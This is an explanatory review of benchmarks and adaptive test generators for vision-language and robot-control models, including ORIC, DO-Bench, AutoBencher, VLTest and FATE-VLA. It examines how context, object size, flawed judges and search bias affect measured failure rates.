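Before building the benchmark, the team took 50 POPE questions, half with the answer yes and half no. They kept the photographs and the answers but asked about different objects. For a photograph of a cow in the countryside, "Is there a truck in the image?" became "Is there a sheep in the image?" For one of a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat, both of which were in the picture.

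The score is macro F1, here the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", and guessing would score about 50. Four models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the rewritten ones. LLaVA-v1.6-13B fell from 98.0 to 57.9 and Janus-Pro-7B from 96.0 to 58.0.

The figures for the other two models contain errors. The paper gives InternVL3-9B an F1 of 58.00 on the rewritten questions, with a precision of 56.16 and a recall of 56.00. This is impossible because an F1 score cannot exceed the average of precision and recall. The first version of the paper also lists a recall of 60.32 for GPT-4o, and the revision lists the same figure for GPT-5. That recall is impossible because, with 25 questions of each kind, recall averaged over the two answers can only change in steps of 2 points, or half a point if the team averaged over four wordings.

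The pilot also exaggerates the drop because its original questions were unusually easy. InternVL3 answered all 50 correctly, but only 88.7% of the questions in the larger POPE set. If the 50 had been a random sample of that set, the chance of a perfect score would have been about 1 in 400.

The rewritten questions may also have been unusually hard. CLIP similarity between the photograph and the absent object, multiplied by 100, averaged 20.2 for the original "no" questions and 22.9 for the rewritten ones. It averaged 24.3 for ORIC questions about the same photographs, so by this measure ORIC's questions should be even harder. Yet models do far better on ORIC than on the rewritten questions. Those hand-written questions were probably difficult for reasons CLIP similarity does not capture, such as resemblance between objects (a sheep and a cow) or broad terms like "vehicle".

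### Results on 2,000 questions

The revised benchmark covers 18 vision-language models and two object detectors. Each vision-language model's score is an average over four wordings of each question. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on ORIC | Present objects found, ORIC | Absent objects denied, ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.03 | 79.55 | 74.6% | 84.7% |
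| GPT-5 | 88.56 | 78.61 | 70.9% | 86.6% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.68 | 76.87 | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| Molmo-7B | 81.03 | 71.95 | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 83.85 | 61.99 | 38.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 33.33 | 33.33 | 0% | 100% |

(For GPT-5, the last column follows from its overall recall. The paper prints 88.62%, which does not fit its other figures.)

The three best models score 8 to 12 points lower on ORIC than on POPE, a much smaller drop than the 40 points in the pilot. Molmo would score very well on hard positives alone because it readily answers yes, and GLM-4v would score very well on hard negatives alone because it readily answers no.

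Llama-3.2-11B always answers no, so its F1 for "yes" is 0. For "no", its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.67. The average of the two F1 scores is 33.33. The model gets the same score on POPE, so this result doesn't show how context affects it. In the first version, the team also asked four of the better models to reason step by step, but this did not consistently help.

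POPE and ORIC differ in more than context, so a test that changes one selection step at a time is more informative. The team replaced the selected present objects, the selected absent objects, or both with random ones.

| Model | Present objects found: random → selected | Absent objects denied: random → selected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0% → 74.3% | 97.2% → 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 81.5% → 71.9% | 96.1% → 84.5% |
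| InternVL3-9B | 80.9% → 68.8% | 97.8% → 81.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 95.5% → 91.6% | 85.5% → 53.1% |

Each step alone makes the questions harder, and using CLIP to select absent objects has the larger effect in all four rows. But a selection rule can make questions harder for reasons other than context.

### How much of the drop comes from object size

All of ORIC's present objects come from the smaller half of the objects in their photograph. Small objects (less than 24 × 24 points) make up 44.8% of the present objects in ORIC and 27.6% in POPE, while large objects (at least 96 × 96 points) make up 14.0% in ORIC and 37.4% in POPE. Li and colleagues therefore compared recall within three size classes. These results are from the first version of the paper, which tested GPT-4o.

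| Model | Small: POPE → ORIC | Medium: POPE → ORIC | Large: POPE → ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 68.2% → 38.7% | 81.0% → 56.6% | 94.2% → 72.0% |
| InternVL3-9B | 82.3% → 63.6% | 90.4% → 77.6% | 96.3% → 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% → 77.5% | 89.4% → 81.0% | 94.9% → 87.4% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 83.7% → 78.4% | 93.2% → 84.2% | 96.5% → 87.4% |

Recall falls in every cell, by 13.5 points on average. These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the different mix of sizes contributes. If POPE had ORIC's mix, InternVL3's recall on POPE would be

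0.448 × 82.3 + 0.412 × 90.4 + 0.140 × 96.3 = 87.6

InternVL3 scores 90.4 with POPE's own mix of sizes and 72.6 on ORIC. The mix of sizes accounts for 2.8 of the 17.8 points it loses. The same calculation gives 5.3 of 31.6 points for Emu3, 2.4 of 9.3 for GPT-4o and 2.4 of 9.8 for Janus-Pro, which is between a sixth and a quarter of each model's drop.

Size differences within the three classes may account for more of the drop. An object of 10 × 10 points and one of 23 × 23 both count as small, and ORIC may contain more of the smaller ones. Li and colleagues conclude that context is the main cause of the drop. The comparison makes it unlikely that size is the main cause, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

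The selected objects may be of rarer kinds. A language model given only the information that a room contains a couch and a TV will probably answer no to "hair drier" and yes to "chair", because chairs are more common. Hair driers may be harder to recognise anywhere, even in a bathroom. A better comparison would use the same kind of object at the same size, in photographs where the language model answers yes and in photographs where it answers no. COCO's annotations would make this possible for common objects. Merlo and colleagues came closer to this by comparing generated objects that fitted the scene with ones that did not.

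### Lookalikes and a judge that is also a contestant

The absent objects have a different problem, which is that they can look like objects in the image. A sheep is plausible near a cow, but it also resembles one. If a model wrongly reports a sheep, the error may come from the context, meaning the field and the cow, or from mistaking the cow for a sheep. CLIP probably makes this worse, because a photograph of a cow is likely to match the word "sheep" better than the word "fence", even if fences are just as common in fields.

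The result for Grounding DINO fits this suspicion. This detector looks for a region that matches a word. When CLIP chose the absent objects, its rate of correct denials fell by 32 points, more than that of any vision-language model tested. Its boxes could show whether resemblance or context caused the errors. A box for "sheep" around the cow would mean that the detector confused two similar animals, while a box on empty grass would make context the more likely cause. A test of vision-language models could separate questions about lookalikes from questions about absent objects that only share a setting, such as a missing keyboard in front of a monitor.

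The revised paper names GPT-5 as the language model that selected the present objects, but GPT-4o probably selected them, and the team probably never repeated the selection with GPT-5. The first version of the paper names GPT-4o, and the ORIC scores of all 18 models and detectors that appear in both versions are identical to two decimal places. New questions would almost certainly have changed those scores. The choice of selector matters because the revised paper also reports a score for GPT-5, and sets built from a reference model's errors, like ImageNet-A, tend to be unfair to that model.

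The arrangement does not seem to have hurt either model's results much. GPT-4o found 6.3 percentage points fewer of the selected present objects than of random ones. The drop was 6.1 points for Janus-Pro, 12.1 for InternVL3 and 18.5 for Emu3. The selection used only object names, so it did not target pictures that the selector misreads. A similar bias may affect the absent objects, because a vision-language model that uses CLIP to encode images could make the same mistakes as CLIP.

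The team's analysis of errors that persisted under all four wordings does not settle the cause either. They sorted these errors by whether they were due to the overall scene, to objects that usually occur together, or to a missing object that would complete a set. They describe 100 cases for each of three models, but the published counts add up to 50 per model. Scene-level errors were the most common, with 23 to 25 per model, and the team takes this as a sign that overall scenes are the greatest challenge. But about half of the questions in the hand-checked sample were also of this kind. Completing a set looks harder by comparison, since it accounted for 16% to 22% of the errors and only about 11% of the questions, though these are small numbers.

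### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Suppose that a model really does fail because of context. The cause might be a lack of unusual scenes in its training data, or something about the model that more data of the same kind would not fix. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They give a trained model a small dose of examples from the challenge set, continue training, and then measure its performance on new examples from both the challenge set and the original test set. There are three clear outcomes:

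1. The gap closes, and the model does as well as before on the original test. The original training data probably lacked variety.
2. Neither score changes. The challenge set has probably exposed a weakness of the model itself.
3. The score on the original test falls, whether or not the challenge score rises. The two datasets probably follow different patterns, and the model has moved from one to the other.

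They tried this on five challenge sets for natural language inference and one for reading comprehension. Two models took each test.

| Challenge set | How it differs from the original data | Result after fine-tuning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap for one model | 1 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | same | 1 |
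| Spelling errors | a misspelt word | little improvement | 2 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | little improvement, from a gap of only 2.5 points | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | sentences about quantities | gap closes, original score falls | 3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | a distracting sentence added to the end of a passage | over 60% of the gap closes for one model, original score falls | 3 |

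The hundred examples that fixed the first two failures amounted to less than 0.03% of the original training data. With so few examples, the models probably learned to ignore an unfamiliar phrase rather than learning what negation means.

On the numerical set, one model closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but it had probably not learned arithmetic. In this set, 35% of the second sentences contain "more than" or "less than", and the correct answer for 95% of those is "neutral". Three simple rules can answer over 80% of the questions correctly. Similarly, a model can improve on Adversarial SQuAD by ignoring the last sentence of every passage, where the distraction always appears. Liu and colleagues also warn that the method is uninformative if nearly all the challenge examples have the same answer, because the model can learn to give that answer.

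*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) points out that most of this evidence comes from the inference task, and that overfitting to quirks of the challenge set may have caused the drop on ordinary reading comprehension. So even when fine-tuning raises the challenge score, researchers still need to check what the model has learned.

### What ORIC's 600 training questions can show

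The revised ORIC paper includes a similar experiment, in which the team trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions by reinforcement fine-tuning. The model made eight attempts at each question, writing its reasoning and then a final yes or no. The reward depended on that final answer, and training made rewarded answers more likely. F1 on ORIC rose to 82.79, compared with 79.55 in the main results.

That gain of 3.2 points is 38% of the 8.5-point gap between the model's scores on ORIC and POPE. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, some of the failure may come from a lack of suitable training data. The remaining 62% is not good evidence of a weakness in the model, because more training or a different training method might have closed more of the gap. The amount of training was not small, though, since the model went through the 600 questions 15 times. Part of the gain may also come from practice with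 the prompt's format, which asks for reasoning before the answer.

The more serious problem is how ORIC pairs objects with answers. The language model did not expect any of the present objects, and CLIP ranked all the absent ones as fitting the scene. A model could therefore score well by answering yes when an object seems out of place and no when it seems to belong. It would rely on context as much as before, but in the opposite direction, like the car detector that may have learned to answer "no car" whenever there was a road.

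Ordinary questions would expose such a model, because it would deny the chair in a dining room and report a truck that isn't there. The paper gives no POPE score after the fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the experiment ended in the first outcome or the third. Training would no longer reward reversing expectations if the training set included both expected and unexpected objects for each answer. Random questions about the same photographs would be a good test.

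### Models of 2026

GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL are the newest models in ORIC's results. The closest evidence on somewhat later models comes from *DO-Bench*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They used an image generator to create 124 scenes, each with an unusual object, and then edited out an object one would expect there. As in ORIC, models answer yes-or-no questions about both objects.

*DO-Bench* tries to separate two causes of error. It tests for weak perception by cropping the picture, first to the unusual object and its neighbours and then to the object alone. It tests for the influence of expectations by keeping the picture unchanged and putting a misleading sentence before the question. When the object is present, these sentences range from "I suspect there is no" such object, through "I believe", to "I am certain". Each scene has ten questions, for a total of 1,240.

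| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Present objects found in cropped pictures | Resistance to misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 92.7% | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5% | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 81.1% | 61.6 |

The last column is 100 minus the average error rate across the levels of the sentence, with present and absent objects weighted equally. The figures for the first three models are approximate. For example, Gemini's precision and recall imply that it answered yes to 61% of the questions, but the paper reports 68%.

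The newer models clearly do better than Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, though they still make errors. For most models, cropping reduced the number of present objects they missed, so the full scene had contributed to those misses. Misleading surroundings are only one possible reason for this, as with the ImageNet-A crops. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 still missed more than one in ten present objects in the crops, and those misses need another explanation, such as the objects being small or poorly drawn.

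The misleading sentences are also a different kind of context from ORIC's. A model that accepts "I am certain there is no umbrella" is deferring to the user, which it might do even in a scene full of umbrellas. *DO-Bench* has no ordinary objects in the same scenes for comparison, so it does not measure how much an unusual setting lowers recognition. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on 50 real photographs and found the same trends, so the generated images are probably not the only reason for the errors.

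*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) also reports that accuracy drops significantly on counterintuitive images, even when the questions are about visible attributes. At least one of the models it tested, Llama-3.2-11B, is from the older group ORIC already covered.

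## Test generators that search for a particular model's failures

ORIC tests every model on the same 2,000 questions, which were selected by fixed rules without regard to how the tested models answer. An adaptive test generator instead proposes a test, runs the model, checks the answer, and uses the result to choose the next test. For example, it can try more street signs if the model misreads one, or move on to something else if the model reads it correctly. The Bayesian search over dog pictures worked this way, but a person had to list the attributes, and in AdaVision a person judged the answers. Other generators use models for most of this work.

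A generator that uses earlier results to choose new tests can find more failures than a fixed test set in the same number of runs. But it depends more on judging the model's outputs correctly, because a wrong verdict affects which tests come next as well as the score.

### AutoBencher: searching over topics

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, searched for topics on which language models do unexpectedly badly. GPT-4 proposes a topic, such as important events in World War II, and writes about 50 questions on it. Other models then answer them. A good topic should meet four objectives, which the team defines using the list v of the tested models' accuracies on that topic:

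- Salience is a yes-or-no condition. For factual topics, the matching Wikipedia article must have at least 500,000 page views.
- Difficulty is 1 − max(v), the error rate of the best model.
- Separability is the mean of |v − mean(v)|, which is large if the models' accuracies are far apart.
- Novelty is 1 − the rank correlation between v and v̂, where v̂ is the best linear prediction of v from the models' accuracies on existing benchmarks. It is 0 if the existing benchmarks already predict the order of the models.

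Among the salient topics, AutoBencher picks the one with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 · separability

Suppose (with invented numbers) that three models get 80%, 60% and 40% of the questions right. Difficulty is 0.2 and separability is 0.13. If existing benchmarks predicted the opposite order for the first two models, the rank correlation and novelty would both be 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.3 = 2.0.

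The search runs for eight rounds of five topics each. In every round, GPT-4 is given the earlier topics and one tested model's accuracy on them, and is asked for topics on which accuracy will be low. The search uses novelty and separability only at the end, because computing them requires running all 17 models. A run costs about $15.

A language model that writes questions from memory may get the answers wrong, and it cannot easily write questions that are too hard for a model as good as itself. Li and colleagues therefore give GPT-4 privileged information, which the tested models do not receive. This information is a set of Wikipedia articles for factual questions, Python libraries that compute the answers for mathematical questions, and a translation system for questions in other languages. For example, GPT-4 can ask about a detail in an article on the Permian extinction even if it would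 not otherwise have known the answer. When GPT-4 wrote economics questions without the articles, the best models answered all of them correctly and the median model answered 95% correctly.

The table compares AutoBencher's questions with those from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. It also includes a control in which crowdworkers with access to Wikipedia wrote questions on the topics AutoBencher found.

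| Subject | Novelty: MMLU | Novelty: AutoBencher | Novelty: people, same topic | Difficulty: MMLU | Difficulty: AutoBencher | Difficulty: people, same topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.103 | 0.440 | 0.269 |
| Economics | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.056 | 0.321 | 0.130 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.400 | 0.475 | 0.268 |

Averaged over the three subjects, AutoBencher raises novelty by 0.27 and difficulty by 0.23, which the paper reports as gains of 27% and 22%. In the paper's own results, however, difficulty falls from 0.606 to 0.113 for questions in other languages, and separability falls from 0.178 to 0.122 for mathematics, so the improvements do not hold in all domains as the paper claims. The comparison also favors AutoBencher, because it sets the best of about 20 narrow topics against whole school and college subjects.

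When people wrote the questions, the average gain in difficulty fell from 0.23 to 0.04, while the gain in novelty fell only from 0.27 to 0.17. The topics therefore seem to explain much of the change in the models' ranking, but little of the extra difficulty. The crowdworkers may have written easier questions, although they were told to write challenging ones. GPT-4's questions may also be hard because the expected answers are more specific than the questions call for. One asks about the fate of ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, in the Permian extinction. The expected answer is that they suffered a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event. A model that sensibly replied that most of them died out could still be marked wrong.

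The human check of correctness would not catch this problem, because it tested whether the source supports the expected answer and not whether other answers could also be correct. Annotators compared each factual answer with the source article, and doctoral students checked the mathematics. They found errors in about 5% of the answers, ranging from 3% in mathematics to 7% in history.

The crowdworkers' questions also help to test individual discoveries. Gemini Pro usually ranked sixth of the 17 models in economics, but it came 15th on GPT-4's questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. It also came 15th on the crowdworkers' questions, so this weakness is probably real. On the Permian extinction, it fell from seventh to 14th with GPT-4's questions but came fifth with the crowdworkers' questions.

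Even the Fordism result may come from only about 42 questions. Li and colleagues describe generating 300 to 500 questions for a chosen topic, but the accuracies they report for Fordism are all multiples of 1/42. With so few questions, Gemini Pro's 48% and the much smaller Mistral-7B's 57% differ by only four answers.

### Missing knowledge or misleading context

A model can be weak on a topic without any context shift. If it never learned the facts about Fordism, for example, it will fail questions about them however they are worded. In a context shift, the model has what it needs to answer correctly, but something else in the input points to a different answer. To tell the two apart, a tester has to keep the fact the same and change what surrounds it.

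GPT-5's claim that Montreal is further north than London shows how this could work. A tester could ask for the latitude of each city separately. If the model gives both correctly, it has the knowledge, and something about the comparison causes the error, perhaps Montreal's cold climate. If it gets a latitude wrong, missing knowledge is the simpler explanation. For the questions about Fordism, a tester could show the model the Wikipedia article and ask them again. If the errors disappear, the model probably lacked the facts.

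AutoBencher does neither, so either explanation could account for its weak topics. Its non-English questions come closest to a controlled test, because GPT-4 writes them in English before translating them. If a model answers the English version correctly but the translation incorrectly, it knows the fact, which leaves the language and the quality of the translation as possible causes of the error.

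### A questioner trained on another model's errors

In AutoBencher, only the prompt of the question-writing model changes. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train the question writer itself by reinforcement learning, as in ORIC's fine-tuning experiment. The questioner, a small vision-language model, writes two questions about a COCO photograph. The answerer, the model under test, answers them and does not change during training. A larger model, the verifier, decides whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct.

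A question is valid (V = 1) if it is grammatical, asks one thing, requires looking at the picture and has an unambiguous answer. C is 1 if the answerer gets it right. Leaving out two scaling constants, the reward is

R = (δ_meaning + δ_opening) · V · (1 − C) − (1 − V)

The first part rewards valid questions that the answerer gets wrong, and the second subtracts a penalty for invalid ones. The two δ terms reward variety. δ_meaning is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier failure on the same photograph. δ_opening is 1 / (1 + k), where k is the number of times the question's first two words already occur in a record covering the whole dataset.

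Suppose a question begins with "How many", the record already contains nine questions with that opening, and the question has a similarity of 0.8 to an earlier failure. If the answerer gets it wrong, the reward is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the answerer gets a question wrong that has a new opening and a similarity of 0.3, the reward is 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. The reward is 0 for a valid question that the answerer gets right and −1 for an invalid question.

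The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and answerer.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Distinct skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe, which follows up on the answerer's first replies | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 |
| Trained with the full reward | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |
| Trained without the variety terms | 89.7% | 66.7% | 108 |

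The 126 and 109 count the skills that a method's valid questions require, such as reading a sign or comparing parts, whether or not the answerer failed, although the paper's conclusion describes them as numbers of failures. A skill counts only if more than 20 questions require it. The trained questioners covered 11 skills that no baseline covered, including damage detection and judging how connectors fit together, though a baseline may have asked a few questions about some of them. The baselines covered six skills that the trained questioners did not. The answerer failed on about half of the questions in the 11 skills, compared with 28% in the six.

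Without the variety terms (last row of the table), training produced the highest failure rate, but the questioner kept reusing a few question templates and covered about as many skills as it had before training.

Jain and colleagues do not sort the failures by whether context caused them. As training went on, the questions became longer and described objects by their position or surface instead of naming them. One question asks for the traffic light to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A model may fail on it because the wording is complicated, even if it recognises the traffic light. Asking about the same traffic light in plain words would help show whether the model failed because of the wording or because it did not recognise the object.

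### VLTest: four versions of every test

A tester who changes both the image and the text of a test needs to know which change caused an error. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) runs four versions of each test, called cells, which pair the original or changed image with the original or changed text. This example shows a model's answers to a question about a photograph of brown donuts.

| | "What color are the donuts?" | "Which color do these donuts have?" |
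|---|---|---|
| Original image | brown | brown |
| Image with different shading | brown | yellow |

The donuts are brown in both images, so "yellow" is wrong. The model answers correctly when only the shading or only the question's wording changes, so Duan and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of the two.

VLTest edits an image by first using a network to compress it into a 32 × 32 grid. Each cell holds one of 8,192 codes, which work like a vocabulary of small visual patterns. VLTest replaces the 15 most frequent codes wherever they occur, then turns the grid back into an image. Compression alone can alter small details, so the "original" image in the table is also a compressed and restored copy, which ensures that the two rows differ only in the edit.

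VLTest changes a text by paraphrasing it, swapping some of the words, and keeping the versions closest in meaning to the original. Filters then remove changes that are likely to alter the correct answer. The filter for texts keeps a new version only if a language model classifies it and the original as implying each other.

For each starting image and text, VLTest first tests up to 500 image changes and 500 text changes separately, then up to 1,000 combinations. It starts with pairs in which the model handled both changes correctly on their own. In the main experiment, this ordering raised the yield from 122 to 142 attributed failures per 1,000 combinations. It avoids using runs on pairs that could hardly count because one of the changes already causes an error alone, but it does not predict where the model is weak.

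### Checking whether the answer should have changed

VLTest treats a test as a candidate failure if the model's output differs from the known answers to the original. The output may still be correct, because an edit can change the colour of an object or the meaning of a question. A separate vision-language model, Llama 4 Maverick, therefore judges candidates in two calls. In the first call, it compares the original and changed inputs and decides whether the known answers still hold. It does not see the tested model's output at this stage, so the output cannot influence what it considers the correct answer. In the second call, it decides whether the output is wrong.

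The main experiment used 100 starting inputs for each of six combinations of task and model. The tasks were matching captions to images, judging statements about pairs of images, and answering questions. VLTest produced 148,314 candidate failures, and the judge confirmed 81.7% of them. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had changed. The rest were invalid or undecided, or the model had given a correct answer in different words, such as a synonym.

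Duan and colleagues then asked nine graduate students to label samples of the reported failures. Across all the methods compared, the students agreed with 80.0% to 94.6% of them, depending on the task and the kind of failure. For VLTest, the range was 88.8% to 94.6%. The students agreed with 89.5% of the attributed failures on the task with statements, but the samples were small, and the 95% interval runs from 75% to 97%. Multiplying the judge's confirmation rate by the students' agreement rate suggests that a person would accept roughly three quarters of the original candidates as failures.

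Of the 110,152 candidates with both changes, VLTest rejected 22.5% and attributed the rest to the combination. Checking the input with both changes accounted for 19.7 percentage points of the rejections, and checking the two inputs with a single change accounted for another 2.8. The 2.8 points understate the value of the single-change checks, because VLTest had already used them to put suitable pairs first. Some of these points also come from contradictory verdicts by the judge, which do not show that the model failed on a single change.

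The joint input needs its own check because two changes that are harmless separately can together alter the correct answer. For example, a caption might mention a blue tennis court that is dark blue in the image. The caption remains acceptable if only the court is changed to turquoise or only the word "blue" is changed to "navy". With both changes, the caption is wrong, and a model that rejects it is right. The correct answer changed in this way in 8.3% of the joint candidates.

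Attribution to a combination does not mean that the two changes interact in some special way. Each may push the model part of the way towards a wrong answer, so that it fails only when both are present. For models that expose their output scores, the team measured a margin, the log-probability of the best correct answer minus that of the wrong answer given to the joint input. If the effects simply add, then

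predicted joint margin = image-only margin + text-only margin − original margin

A positive predicted margin means that the model should still have preferred the correct answer. Here are two invented cases:

| Original | Image changed | Text changed | Predicted for both | Measured for both | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | additive |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | interaction |

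Only 16.5% of the 84,768 attributed failures that the team could classify this way were interactions. Testing each change separately would also have missed the others, but two small effects are enough to explain them.

These failures do not measure context shifts either, because VLTest replaces codes throughout the image and can alter the object, its surroundings or both. In the donut example, it altered the donuts. The four-cell design could test context if only the background changed. A tester could pair each background, ordinary or unusual, with a neutral question and with one that contains a misleading claim, like those in *DO-Bench*. Comparing the four cells would show whether the background, the claim or only the two together made the model miss the object.

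### FATE-VLA: searching for scenes in which a robot fails

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive testing to robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each test places one of seven objects on a simulated table, and the model is instructed to pick it up with a robot arm. The simulator records whether the arm grasps and lifts the object, so the testing loop doesn't need a language model to judge the results.

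A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learns which objects, positions and orientations tend to cause failures. One version of the search then chooses the scene with the highest score

α · p + (1 − α) · d

where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the scaled distance to the nearest scene already tested. The weight α rises during the search to a maximum of 0.85, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on likely failures.

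GR00T-N1.6, one of the four models tested, failed in 35.6% of random scenes and in 62.8% of those chosen with this score. Another version, which picks the most unusual scene in which the forest predicts a failure, reached 65.3%. Choosing scenes for variety alone gave 36.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from predicting failures.

### Wrong verdicts and repeated weaknesses

A faulty judge can steer a search towards its own mistakes. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gets 10% of questions wrong on topic A and 5% on topic B. The judge catches all of these errors, but it also marks 2% of the correct answers on A and 20% of those on B as wrong. The apparent failure rates are

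A: 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 11.8%
B: 5% + 0.95 × 20% = 24%

The search will concentrate on B, although the model does better there. Running more tests makes this worse, because most of the new "failures" will be correct answers.

The three systems that use a language model as a judge guard against this in different ways. AutoBencher relies on privileged information and later human checks. VLTest uses a judge from a different model family than any of the tested models. Jain and colleagues train against one verifier and compute the final scores with another model, Gemini 3 Flash. People agreed with Gemini's verdicts on validity in 80% of 2,000 cases and on failures in 75% of 1,200. Jain and colleagues conclude that the gains reflect genuine failures. But because people disagreed with a quarter of the failure verdicts, the difference between 47.6% and 39.9% could shift if the trained questioner has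 learned to write questions that both models tend to misjudge.

A search can also produce thousands of failures that share one cause. The 85,390 attributed failures in VLTest's main experiment come from 600 pairings of a model with a starting input, or about 142 per pairing. Duan and colleagues note that these are failing inputs, not distinct faults. They also report an average of 106 different image changes and 102 different text changes per starting input. The edits vary, but the same weakness could still explain many of the failures.

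FATE-VLA measures coverage as the share of objects on which a robot model fails at least once. The version that found the most failures for GR00T-N1.6 covered 84.8% of the objects, fewer than the 95.7% that random testing covered. The version with the weighted score covered 97.1%, but its failure rate was 2.5 percentage points lower. If a search finds many failures with few objects, a developer may fix one problem and overlook others.

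### Why a search count is not a failure rate in use

The abstract of *FATE-VLA* describes GR00T-N1.6's success rate as dropping from 64.4% to 34.7%. The robot model had not become worse. The search had chosen harder scenes. Suppose that a robot fails in 80% of scenes with the object near the edge of the table and in 20% of the others. If 10% of the scenes in use are near the edge, it fails in

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26%

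of them. If a search places 75% of its tests near the edge, the same robot fails in 65%. A tester who knows how common each kind of scene is in use can correct for this, but only with failure rates from randomly chosen scenes of each kind. A search also picks out the hardest scenes near the edge, so its own results would still give too high an estimate.

The random baseline in *FATE-VLA* avoids this bias, but the 35.6% rate comes from one task with seven objects placed at random in a simulator, and a kitchen would have different objects in different places.

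The measured failure rate also depends on the strength of the questioner. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the answerer Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 29.4% of the valid questions from a small trained questioner and on 39.0% of those from a larger one. On questions about user interfaces, its failure rate rose from 23.5% to 50.0%. A developer who compares two models should therefore give both the same tests, including some that no search selected. VLTest starts only from inputs that the tested model answers correctly, so its rates for different models come from different starting inputs, and Duan and colleagues warn against using those rates to rank models.
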